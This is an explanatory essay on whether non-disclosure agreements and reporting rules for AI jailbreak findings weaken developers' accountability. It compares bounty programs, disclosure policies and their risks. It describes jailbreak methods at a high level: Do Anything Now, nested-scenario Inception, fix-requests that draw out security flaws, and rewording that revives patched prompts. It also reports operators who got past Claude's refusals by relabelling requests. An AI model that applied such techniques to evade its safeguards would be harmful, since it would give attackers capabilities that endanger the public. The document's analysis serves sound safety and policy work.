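# Does keeping AI jailbreak findings confidential weaken accountability for AI developers?

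## What a jailbreak is and what accountability requires

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model does something its developer meant to prevent. Researchers, companies and governments have been finding jailbreaks since the first public chatbots, and still find them in the newest systems. Many findings never reach the public. Some testers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information. Others report under a developer's own rules, or test for a government that passes on the results privately. Critics object that customers, courts and regulators then cannot tell what a developer knew about its model's weaknesses, or whether it acted. Defenders of confidentiality reply that publishing a jailbreak gives attackers a working method.

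### How safeguards work and how a jailbreak beats them

Developers use several safeguards at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also use classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. Finally, they search past conversations for signs of misuse so they can shut down an attack that got through. *Path to Astra* (2026) lists these layers for Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing for release. Anthropic described much the same safeguards, plus limits on access, for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

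Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. This "safety margin" causes some ordinary work to be refused. It also blunts some jailbreaks, because a prompt that only just evades the classifiers may reach only harmless material. A user who defeats one layer of safeguards also still faces the others. When an independent researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic responded that getting past the model's refusals does not switch off the classifiers, and that some of the outputs shown had not come from Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported.

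A jailbreak is a request worded, or wrapped in extra text, so that a model's safeguards let it through. In a fairly harmless example from June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify several security flaws in software, even though Anthropic had set the model's classifiers to block much of the work of finding them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the researchers essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so asking for fixes can produce a list of flaws that asking for the list directly would not. Programmers ask for such fixes every day, and Willison (2026) quoted the assessment that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests."

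### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

According to Anthropic, the Amazon method was a narrow jailbreak, a technique that works for only one or a few requests. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the early example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could attach to almost any question, including ones about hacking, chemical weapons or sexual content, to get an answer. Breadth matters because serious misuse takes many steps. Someone trying to make a weapon has dozens of questions, and a jailbreak that gets only one of them answered helps only a little.

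Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ in how wide a range of requests it must cover. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for techniques that get a model to answer a set of harmful questions about biology. In its writing on Fable 5, the company used the term for a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, such as cyberattacks. CNAS would rate a jailbreak that works throughout one domain below one that works across several. So a developer's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak means little unless readers know which requests the testers tried.

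### Who finds them

Developers search their own models for jailbreaks, partly with automated attackers. They also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. SC Media reported that a public bounty before Fable 5's release drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, though other outside partners found a handful more.

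Government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the GPT-5 period, that the team had broken every model it had tried. He also said the work was getting harder, taking about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

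Independent researchers also look for jailbreaks, often with modest resources. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe one who combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Criminals and armed groups look for jailbreaks too, and the same essay cites reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. These groups don't tell the developer or anyone else who might fix the problem.

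All this leaves the public with limited, conflicting evidence. Davies remarked that jailbreaking looks very easy on Twitter and very hard in some company papers. Both impressions can be accurate, because developers focus their safeguards on a few dangers. The team needed around five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, and around ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. A customer who sees a screenshot of a rude or reckless answer learns almost nothing about the safeguards that matter most.

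### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and easier to test than the common use of "accountability", which often loosely means openness or good behavior. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

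Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the scheme fits a company well enough. The actor is the developer, and its conduct includes how it tested its safeguards, what it learned and what it then did. Three kinds of forum matter most for jailbreaks:

- The public and customers can criticize a developer or take their business elsewhere. Bovens doubted that groups like these always amount to a full forum, because they often lack any real power to judge and sanction.
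- Courts judge conduct against legal standards. In a negligence case, much may turn on what the developer knew before the harm occurred.
- Regulators can put questions to a developer regularly, before anyone has suffered harm, provided the law gives them the power.

Bovens also separates accountability from transparency. Open information is often a precondition for accountability, but it is not enough unless some forum examines it. A developer could publish every jailbreak it knew of and still answer to nobody, while one that kept every jailbreak from the public could still be accountable to a regulator that saw the reports, asked hard questions and could impose a penalty. Whether confidentiality weakens accountability therefore has to be assessed separately for each forum and each kind of information.

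### Six pieces of information

"Disclosing a jailbreak" can mean revealing any of six things, which differ greatly in how useful they are to a forum and to an attacker.

| Information | What a forum can do with it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the jailbreak exists | Start asking questions | Little, beyond a hint that the search will pay |
| How severe it is | Test the developer's safety claims and decide how fast it should have acted | Some guidance on which weakness to pursue |
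| When the developer was told, and what it did | Judge the conduct itself | Little after a fix; before one, news that the flaw is still open |
| The general technique | Ask whether the fix covers similar attacks, and whether other models share the flaw | A good deal, for someone with skill |
| The working prompt | Have an expert confirm the finding and test the fix | A method ready for use |
| The harmful output | Have an expert check the severity | Possibly the dangerous knowledge itself |

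A forum most needs the developer's record of reports and responses, which is of little use to an attacker once a fix is in place. The working prompt is much more useful to an attacker than to a forum. Customers don't need it, and a court or regulator needs it mainly when the parties disagree about the facts, as Anthropic and the researcher did over Fable 5. Even then, an expert can examine it in private.

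The dispute is mainly about the middle of the table, where information that accountability requires can also help attackers. A forum that knows how severe a jailbreak is but not how it works has to take someone's word that the developer fixed the underlying weakness rather than just blocking one prompt. But an attacker who learns the technique may be able to write a working prompt. Disclosing the severity raises a milder version of the same problem until the flaw is fixed.

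In practice, people do separate these pieces. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, issued a public note on a jailbreak called Inception. The note outlines the method, which sets one imagined scenario inside another, and names eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that also provides for telling the public about serious flaws while withholding details that would mainly help malicious users.

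### The argument for disclosure

The worry that private reporting would keep evidence of danger from the public predates most of today's bounty programs. *AI Safety Bounties*, a report that the research organization Rethink Priorities prepared in the first half of 2023, recommended trying such programs but warned of the "suppression of publicly salient warning shots." At the time, people who broke a chatbot usually posted the result online. A bounty that paid them to report privately would keep some of those results from the public. The report's example was OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which attracted 1,500 entries. OpenAI had released none of them by the time of the report.

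Rethink Priorities compared three policies. Open disclosure would raise awareness but could supply attackers with examples. Closed programs would limit leaks but would leave researchers and the public with less to learn from. A structured policy, which withholds only sensitive details, seemed a sensible compromise, but Rethink Priorities noted that it would also give developers an excuse to release nothing. The organization therefore wanted judges to publish submissions by default and to justify publicly any decision to withhold one.

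The evidence for this was thin, consisting of that one contest and an interviewee's view that public testing of Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, had done very little harm while catching policymakers' attention. Sydney's outbursts were also far safer to publicize than a way of getting attack tools out of a 2026 model. But the report was right that testing would become less open. It predicted that bounties would be among the more open forms of testing, yet Anthropic's program now forbids participants to reveal even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

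Put as premises, the argument for disclosure runs as follows:

1. A forum can hold a developer to account only if it can find out what the developer did.
2. For jailbreaks, the conduct that matters is what the developer knew and how it responded.
3. Developers have reasons to play down jailbreaks, so a forum cannot rely on their word alone.
4. The people best placed to check that word are those who found the jailbreaks, and open-ended confidentiality silences them.
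5. Finders could reveal a jailbreak's existence, its severity and the developer's response without giving attackers much help.
6. Confidentiality that covers those facts therefore weakens accountability and buys little safety.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold a similar position. They support the third premise by pointing out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which makes a universal jailbreak embarrassing to admit. They propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs private while letting researchers describe their work at a high level once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

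The fourth premise is strong for the public, which has few other sources, but weaker for a regulator that can demand a developer's records. There is also a practical objection: a developer that expects every report to become public may invite fewer testers, which would leave less to disclose.

### The argument for confidentiality

The opposing argument starts from the attacker:

1. A working jailbreak gives whoever holds it abilities that the safeguards exist to withhold, and in biology or hacking those abilities could do grave harm.
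2. No developer can yet make a model fully resistant, so some jailbreaks will always be open.
3. Publication puts a method into more hands, and a partial description may be enough for a skilled attacker to work out the rest.
4. Only the developer can repair its own safeguards, so a private report already reaches the people who need it.
5. Finders should therefore tell the developer and nobody else, at least until the method stops working.

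Few people in the field dispute the first two premises. Anthropic itself says that perfect resistance does not appear possible today. The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks incorporates the third premise, giving full marks for "discoverability" to a technique that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. How much publication adds to what attackers can find for themselves is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by technique.

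The fourth premise is the weak one. Inception worked on the products of eight companies, so a private report to any one of them would have left the other seven exposed. The premise also assumes that the only reason to tell anyone about a flaw is to get it fixed, but a customer or a court may need to know how a developer behaved even though neither can fix the model. And the conclusion justifies less secrecy than many confidentiality rules impose. It gives good grounds for withholding prompts and dangerous outputs, and often the technique for a time, but much less support for hiding the date of a report and the developer's response once the flaw is gone.

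It can be hard to tell when a flaw has been fixed. In *Anthropic* (2026), iGuRu.gr says a researcher reported two working jailbreaks to the company, which marked them "resolved". According to the researcher, one of them, Inception, later worked on Claude again with the same prompts, and Anthropic did not answer the follow-up reports. If the researcher had signed an NDA covering resolved jailbreaks, the public would not have heard that the fix had failed, though a defender of secrecy can fairly say that the prompts were still dangerous to publish.

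## How contracts and reporting rules keep findings confidential

Most of the secrecy around jailbreaks comes from the contracts that bounty participants sign, the reporting policies that exclude jailbreaks, and the usage rules that every customer accepts. The contracts matter most in biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks and require a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) found that no other leading developer offered outsiders a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

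### One finding, from application to publication

Suppose a researcher thinks a certain trick will get Anthropic's Claude to explain how to make a biological weapon, and wants the reward for proving it. The researcher must first apply, which Anthropic allows at any time of year. Both companies look for relevant experience, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Successful applicants are invited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, and must sign the NDA to join, before they know what they will find.

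Anthropic then gives the researcher free access to a copy of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version, and a set of harmful questions about biology. The researcher looks for one technique that gets detailed answers to all of them and submits it through HackerOne. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an unpublished rubric and pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale. The top reward was $15,000 in Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks, launched in 2024, and $25,000 in a 2025 round that gave testers a system it had not yet released.

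The researcher needs Anthropic's "express consent" to write about the jailbreak. The published terms don't include a procedure for requesting consent, grounds for refusing it or a deadline for Anthropic to answer. They cover "even resolved" jailbreaks, so the researcher still needs consent after the flaw is fixed, and they set no end date for confidentiality. The signed agreement may be more detailed than this public summary. Anthropic, however, can use, share and publish whatever the researcher submitted, indefinitely and without further obligation.

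OpenAI's program is similar. It opened in April 2026 and covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, a coding tool. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to find one prompt that, from a clean chat, got the model to answer all five of the company's biosafety questions without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. The company invited testers from a vetted list and considered other applicants. The NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the model's answers.

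In its July *Bio Bug Bounty* announcement, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts still sign an NDA. OpenAI had the same terms posted in late October.

A researcher who dislikes those terms cannot take the jailbreak to OpenAI's public programs instead. When OpenAI (2026) introduced a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks and directed people who look for them to its private campaigns. The company's other bounty pays for ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that an exceptional critical flaw can now earn $172,000, while other critical flaws in core products have a base reward of up to $30,000. The jailbreak reward falls between these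 amounts, so a researcher who refuses the NDA gives up a substantial sum.

### Whom the researcher can warn

Without permission, a participant in Anthropic's program may reveal only that the program exists and that they belong to it. They must keep everything else confidential, including the questions, the details of the classifiers, the models under test and the names of other participants. They therefore can't announce that they found a jailbreak or, for example, that the company took six months to fix it. OpenAI's wording has the same effect, because "findings" covers the existence of the jailbreak and "communications" covers any message in which OpenAI accepted the report, disputed it or asked for more time. Those messages are roughly the record that a court or regulator would want to see.

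The technique may also work on a rival's model, as Inception did across eight services. A rival developer is "outside of the Program", so on a straightforward reading Anthropic's terms forbid researchers to warn it unless Anthropic agrees. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous. A researcher could argue that a weakness in another company's model is a separate finding, and could cite Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws. In that policy, Anthropic encourages people to report a shared flaw to every company it affects and promises never to restrict such reports. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models, and the published terms of the biology program contain no similar promise.

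Joining both biology programs would not help. The researcher would then have to keep the same technique confidential for both companies, and reporting it to either might breach the agreement with the other. A cautious researcher would warn everyone before signing, but may well discover the technique only after joining.

Governments are also outside the program, and neither company's published terms make an exception for them. Officials may still hear about the jailbreak from the developer. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. That commitment is useful, but it leaves Anthropic to decide which jailbreaks are significant and how to describe them. A participant who thinks a description is too mild has no agreed way to tell the officials.

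The public depends even more on what the developer chooses to say. Anthropic can publish submissions that participants must keep confidential, so it could release the failed attempts while the people behind the successful ones stayed quiet. Some unwelcome results have become public, including the narrow jailbreaks that testers found before Fable 5's release. But a customer who doubts the company's account of a test can't ask the testers whether it is complete.

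### A channel without an NDA

Anthropic applies very different rules to jailbreaks that help with hacking. On June 30, 2026, it announced a new HackerOne channel for reporting them. The next day it restored public access to Fable 5, which it had suspended after the US government imposed export controls. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, and finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Finders may also report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

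By comparison, the rules Anthropic published in May 2026 for its bounty on flaws in its own code and infrastructure offer payment and allow publication.

| Channel | Who can report | Top reward | What the finder may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | That the program exists and that they take part; anything else needs consent |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing about prompts, answers, findings or communications |
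| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, after coordinating the timing; other affected developers may hear of it too |
| Anthropic, flaws in code and infrastructure | HackerOne users | Varies with the flaw | The flaw, after written confirmation; similar flaws elsewhere without restriction |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's different treatment of cyber and biology jailbreaks to pressure. After the suspension, Anthropic badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and it has faced nothing comparable over biology. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A more principled explanation is that software owners can patch a flaw once they know about it, while no comparable fix can protect people against a pathogen recipe. Anthropic notes that security specialists have long thought responsible disclosure of software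 flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This difference supports stricter secrecy for what a biology jailbreak produces, but it does much less to explain why a participant is barred from mentioning, a year after the fix, that the jailbreak existed.

The open channel still leaves Anthropic some control, because researchers and the company must agree on when to publish. In its bounty for code and infrastructure, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to reveal nothing until it confirms in writing that they can, and it sets itself no deadline for doing so. If the cyber channel works the same way, a slow reply could delay publication for a long time. Anthropic has more control over timing when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its rules for those reports have it wait before publishing the details, but it may shorten the wait if publishing earlier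 would help defenders against an attack already under way.

### Developers that do not take jailbreak reports

A company can also keep jailbreaks out of its records without a contract, by declining to accept reports of them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, all exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, already showed the same exclusions at Google and Meta, and listed no bounty at all for xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

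Google has said that a disclosure program is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that users should report problems through its products. It has also argued that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks entirely may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried reporting through Google's products. One option was to give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, which brought no acknowledgement. Another was a form for reporting unlawful content that carried a warning that Google might take no action. Both had room to report a single bad answer but not to describe a jailbreak method.

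The point about sessions makes sense in traditional security, where an attack needs a victim and people who trick their own copy of a program harm nobody. It fits badly when the user wants a weapon and the victims are other people. Individual reports can still be useful even though a complete fix is difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Within about two weeks of the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

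Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how common such exclusions are. They took 264 companies from AI product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and the wider web for a policy on reporting flaws. They found some form of policy or contact for 168 companies, and 48 of these mentioned AI. They sorted the relevant passages by theme, with two people coding a sample separately to check that they agreed, and used archived pages to track changes up to August 2025.

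About 36% of the companies in the study had no public reporting channel. About 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% took reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks anywhere in their policies. The study found that 46 companies clarified how to report AI flaws, 115 had policies that didn't mention AI flaws, and 103 refused AI reports or had no reporting channel.

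Only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded reports about them. By comparison, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports about it. The most common reasons companies gave for excluding an AI problem were that it had no demonstrable security impact or that the model was behaving as expected. OpenAI wrote that such problems "cannot be fixed directly". Even companies that supported AI reports in general could exclude jailbreaks, and Piao and colleagues placed Google and Meta among the most supportive.

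Eleven policies are too few to give a reliable percentage for the industry. Piao and colleagues also read only public documents, so they could not measure private bounties, and a company whose policy doesn't mention jailbreaks may still accept a report. Many of the 264 companies sell products built on someone else's model and can't repair a jailbreak themselves. The study is good evidence that people who find jailbreaks often have no obvious place to report them, but it can't show how companies treat the reports they receive.

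Having no channel for reporting jailbreaks weakens accountability in a different way from an NDA. A developer with a bounty has a dated report in its files, which a court or regulator might one day obtain. A developer that turns reports away may truthfully say later that it had no record of the problem. The finder stays free to speak, and many publish on X, where attackers can read the method as well as the company.

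### Testing without permission

A researcher could avoid the NDA by testing a public model from an ordinary account, but trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies. A developer could close the account or, in principle, take legal action. Companies usually offer security researchers a safe harbor, a promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith, but the typical wording leaves it unclear whether jailbreak testers are protected.

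Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. The policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and systems but expressly excludes "red-teaming", which means testing a model by attacking it. Anthropic does invite people to email it about jailbreaks, so it would struggle to justify suing someone who did. A university's lawyers may still want more than an implied promise. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The policy also rules out only legal action, so Anthropic could still close the researcher's account.

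The newer bounty for code and infrastructure has the same gap. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from it, gives a separate email address for reporting them, and applies its safe harbor to research done "in accordance with this Policy".

Anyone can also use a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page to submit a universal jailbreak that draws out information about biological threats. The page offers neither a reward nor a safe harbor for the testing that produced the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that researchers outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak to developers. That overstates the problem if they mean that there is nowhere to send a report, but it is fairer as a complaint about the lack of protection.

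Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of those that did not mention AI. But a safe harbor usually protects only testing that the policy allows, and few of these policies allowed jailbreaks.

New laws have not obviously filled the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from Disclose.io, examined ten US state bills on the most advanced AI models. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, and none contains a safe harbor for security research done with an AI model's help. Such research mostly uses a model to find flaws in other software, so it overlaps only partly with jailbreak testing, but some people do both and may have to jailbreak a model to get its help.

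An established organization can set its own terms for disclosure, while an individual who wants a bounty has much less bargaining power. The evaluator Transluce, for example, tells developers about universal jailbreaks before publishing, but keeps its freedom to publish, partly to give developers a reason to fix what it finds.

### The older dispute over NDAs

Software researchers argued about whether to publish security flaws long before chatbots. Kendra Albert traced the history in a 2025 talk at the USENIX Security conference, summarized in Schneier (2025), *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*. About thirty years ago, supporters of "full disclosure" said companies would not repair their products unless someone exposed the flaws publicly. Companies replied that publication led to attacks on customers who had no fix yet. The two sides settled on coordinated disclosure, in which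 the finder keeps the flaw confidential for a time while the company repairs it, and then publishes it.

Albert complains that paid bounties have taken away the finder's freedom to publish after a quiet period. Companies send finders to a bounty platform, and some require indefinite confidentiality as a condition of submitting a report. Schneier, a security specialist, argued in 2007 that private reporting works only while publication remains a threat. An open-ended NDA removes the deadline a company would face if it expected an article in three months. Albert wants platforms and companies to ban such agreements and also advises researchers on when contract law makes them unenforceable.

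Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, sees no reason why people should give up their right to speak just to point out a company's faults, possibly without pay. The jailbreak programs do offer benefits in return, including free access to a model and permission to attack it. But her concern about pay applies to OpenAI's April terms, under which only the first complete jailbreak was sure to earn the $25,000. Someone who found a different one a day later could have received a discretionary award or nothing, and would still have had to stay silent. Because the NDA covers communications, that person couldn't have shown anyone else why the company had turned them down.

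It is harder to say whether these terms drive good testers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite largely critical reactions to OpenAI's program on the forum Hacker News, where one person with a relevant interest wrote that an NDA "is a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many capable people stayed away, and people who joined without complaint had no reason to post.

### What an NDA needs to cover

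The companies offer little public defense of their NDAs. Anthropic's stated purpose is "to protect Program confidentiality", which more or less restates the rule. A better defense is easy to make. Its main point, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede, is that publishing a working biology jailbreak before it is fixed could help someone intent on mass murder.

Confidentiality also protects what participants learn about the tests and the models. Anyone who knew OpenAI's five questions could tune a prompt to those five and pass the test without having a general technique, so a leak would spoil the test for everybody. Details of the classifiers would help attackers directly, and testers of an unreleased model see commercial secrets. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market, and a company may be more willing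 to pay well if its payment also keeps the method private. The clause on resolved jailbreaks is useful because a fix may fail, or the same method may still work on another company's model.

These reasons justify much of the confidentiality the NDAs require, including for test questions and classifier details while those are in use, but not for the company's record of reports and fixes. They are also reasons to tell a second developer about a method that still works on its model, since that developer urgently needs to know.

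Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would similarly keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but allow a high-level account later. It would also let researchers tell government bodies about a jailbreak and report a shared one to other developers. The researcher with the Claude jailbreak could then warn OpenAI and the authorities before the flaw was fixed. Later, the researcher could publish an article that left out the prompt and the model's answers but stated which model was vulnerable, roughly what kind of trick worked, and when Anthropic learned of it and fixed it.

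The proposal needs more detail before it could become a contract. "High level" is vague, and someone would have to settle disagreements about what a draft article reveals and whether a fix works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to coordinate disclosure eventually. The exception for governments also needs limits, since some might want to use a biology jailbreak rather than see it fixed. The proposal does not mention test questions or classifier details, which a sensible contract would presumably still protect.

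Paying for jailbreaks while letting finders publish them looks workable, since Anthropic already pays for flaws in its own code and lets finders publish those, and it accepts cyber jailbreaks without an NDA. But as of August 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered both for jailbreaks, so finders had to choose between the reward and the freedom to publish.

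## When publishing a jailbreak helps attackers

Even critics of the NDAs, such as Barton-Cooper and Gleave, don't want finders to post working jailbreaks online. A prompt is easy to copy, it may work on several companies' models, and it can keep working for months.

### Why a published prompt is dangerous

A jailbreak may take an expert hours to find, but once it exists as text, anyone can paste it into a chat window. Publication therefore most helps people who want to cause harm but could never have found the jailbreak themselves. It is also irreversible, because the finder can't take the prompt back from people who have copied it, while telling only the developer leaves the option to publish later.

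Jailbreaks also carry over from one model to another, as they did in ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. They tested 55 from the most prominent families on six models from different developers, trying each jailbreak five times on each of 390 forbidden questions.

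People had written the prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones also worked on other models. The most effective prompt for Google's PaLM 2 got answers 91% of the time, and the most effective for ChatGLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, got them 97% of the time. These figures overstate the jailbreaks' effect, because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice that the models often answered anyway. PaLM 2 answered 53% of all the questions without a jailbreak. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT answered these 5% of the time without a jailbreak and 52% of the time, on average, with one, and the best prompt got an answer every time.

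Five of these prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. A prompt can stay online after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also ran the jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version.

OpenAI had not announced a new safeguard, but the November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak, so the researchers suspected that it was detecting the prompts themselves. Small changes in wording raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to as much as 86%. These models are long obsolete and had far weaker safeguards than the systems of 2026, so the figures don't show how long a jailbreak would last today. Still, public prompts worked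 on versions released months apart, and rewording could partly undo the fix that followed.

When several models share a weakness, as they did with Inception, the danger lasts until every developer has acted, and some may not respond to a report at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Publishing the prompt to force a response would have given the method to everyone with access to the model. The problem is worse for models that people can download and run themselves, including three of the six in the 2023 tests, because the developer can't fix copies already on other people's computers.

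### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

Attackers certainly use AI models to do serious harm. It is much harder to establish whether they learned how from published jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. The group's AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A lone French-speaking activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 political and related organizations, then built a search engine for looking up a political movement's affiliates by name.

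Anthropic's accounts of these cyber operations deal mainly with how the attackers got access to its models and what tools they used. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The activist and another group also used publicly available frameworks for running attacks with AI agents, such as PentAGI. Anthropic does not trace any of the operations to a published jailbreak, but that is weak evidence that none played a part, since a company has good reason not to publicize a prompt that worked on its models. Much of the work may have needed no jailbreak, because writing a scanner or sorting a database looks like ordinary programming.

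Some people got around refusals by improvising, without needing anything a researcher might have published. In an influence operation in the Central African Republic, Claude flagged the political bias in a scheme for scoring radio staff, so the operator gave the scheme a neutral label and carried on. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

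Other reports also leave unclear where attackers got their jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Boko Haram's training in jailbreaking reportedly helps members troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. They do not say where either group got its techniques. WDBO reported that the misuse Anthropic found included a request for help making a virus more harmful. Anthropic (2025) said in an August report that criminals continually look for ways around its protections, but they could be copying other people's methods or inventing their own.

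None of these cases shows a researcher's published jailbreak leading to a known attack. But developers hold most of the evidence that could show whether this has happened. Only a developer can search its own records for a prompt that appeared on X last week and count the people who tried it.

Evidence of misuse does support confidentiality in other ways. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk actors differed from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrated the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. If people with little skill can now run a serious operation with a model's help, a jailbreak they can copy is more dangerous than it was in 2023.

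Attackers also want better models than they have. All the cyber operations in the September report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or on Mythos, its most capable line. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked. A published jailbreak for a model of that class could give such attackers capabilities they have been unable to steal.

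Criminals seem to read security reports. A ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect bug bounty submissions while studying particular targets, and claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies under attack.

### When publishing helps defenders more

Publication can also help defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether it is likely to help them more than it helps attackers. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Some researchers who published similar models borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build the technology anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

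According to Shevlane and Dafoe, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from each other, and whether they can use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they will read and understand it and how much else they need to carry out an attack. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. When the publication includes ready-made attack code, that zone includes people with almost no skill. A complete jailbreak prompt has a similar effect, while a general description mostly helps people who know enough to work out the missing details.

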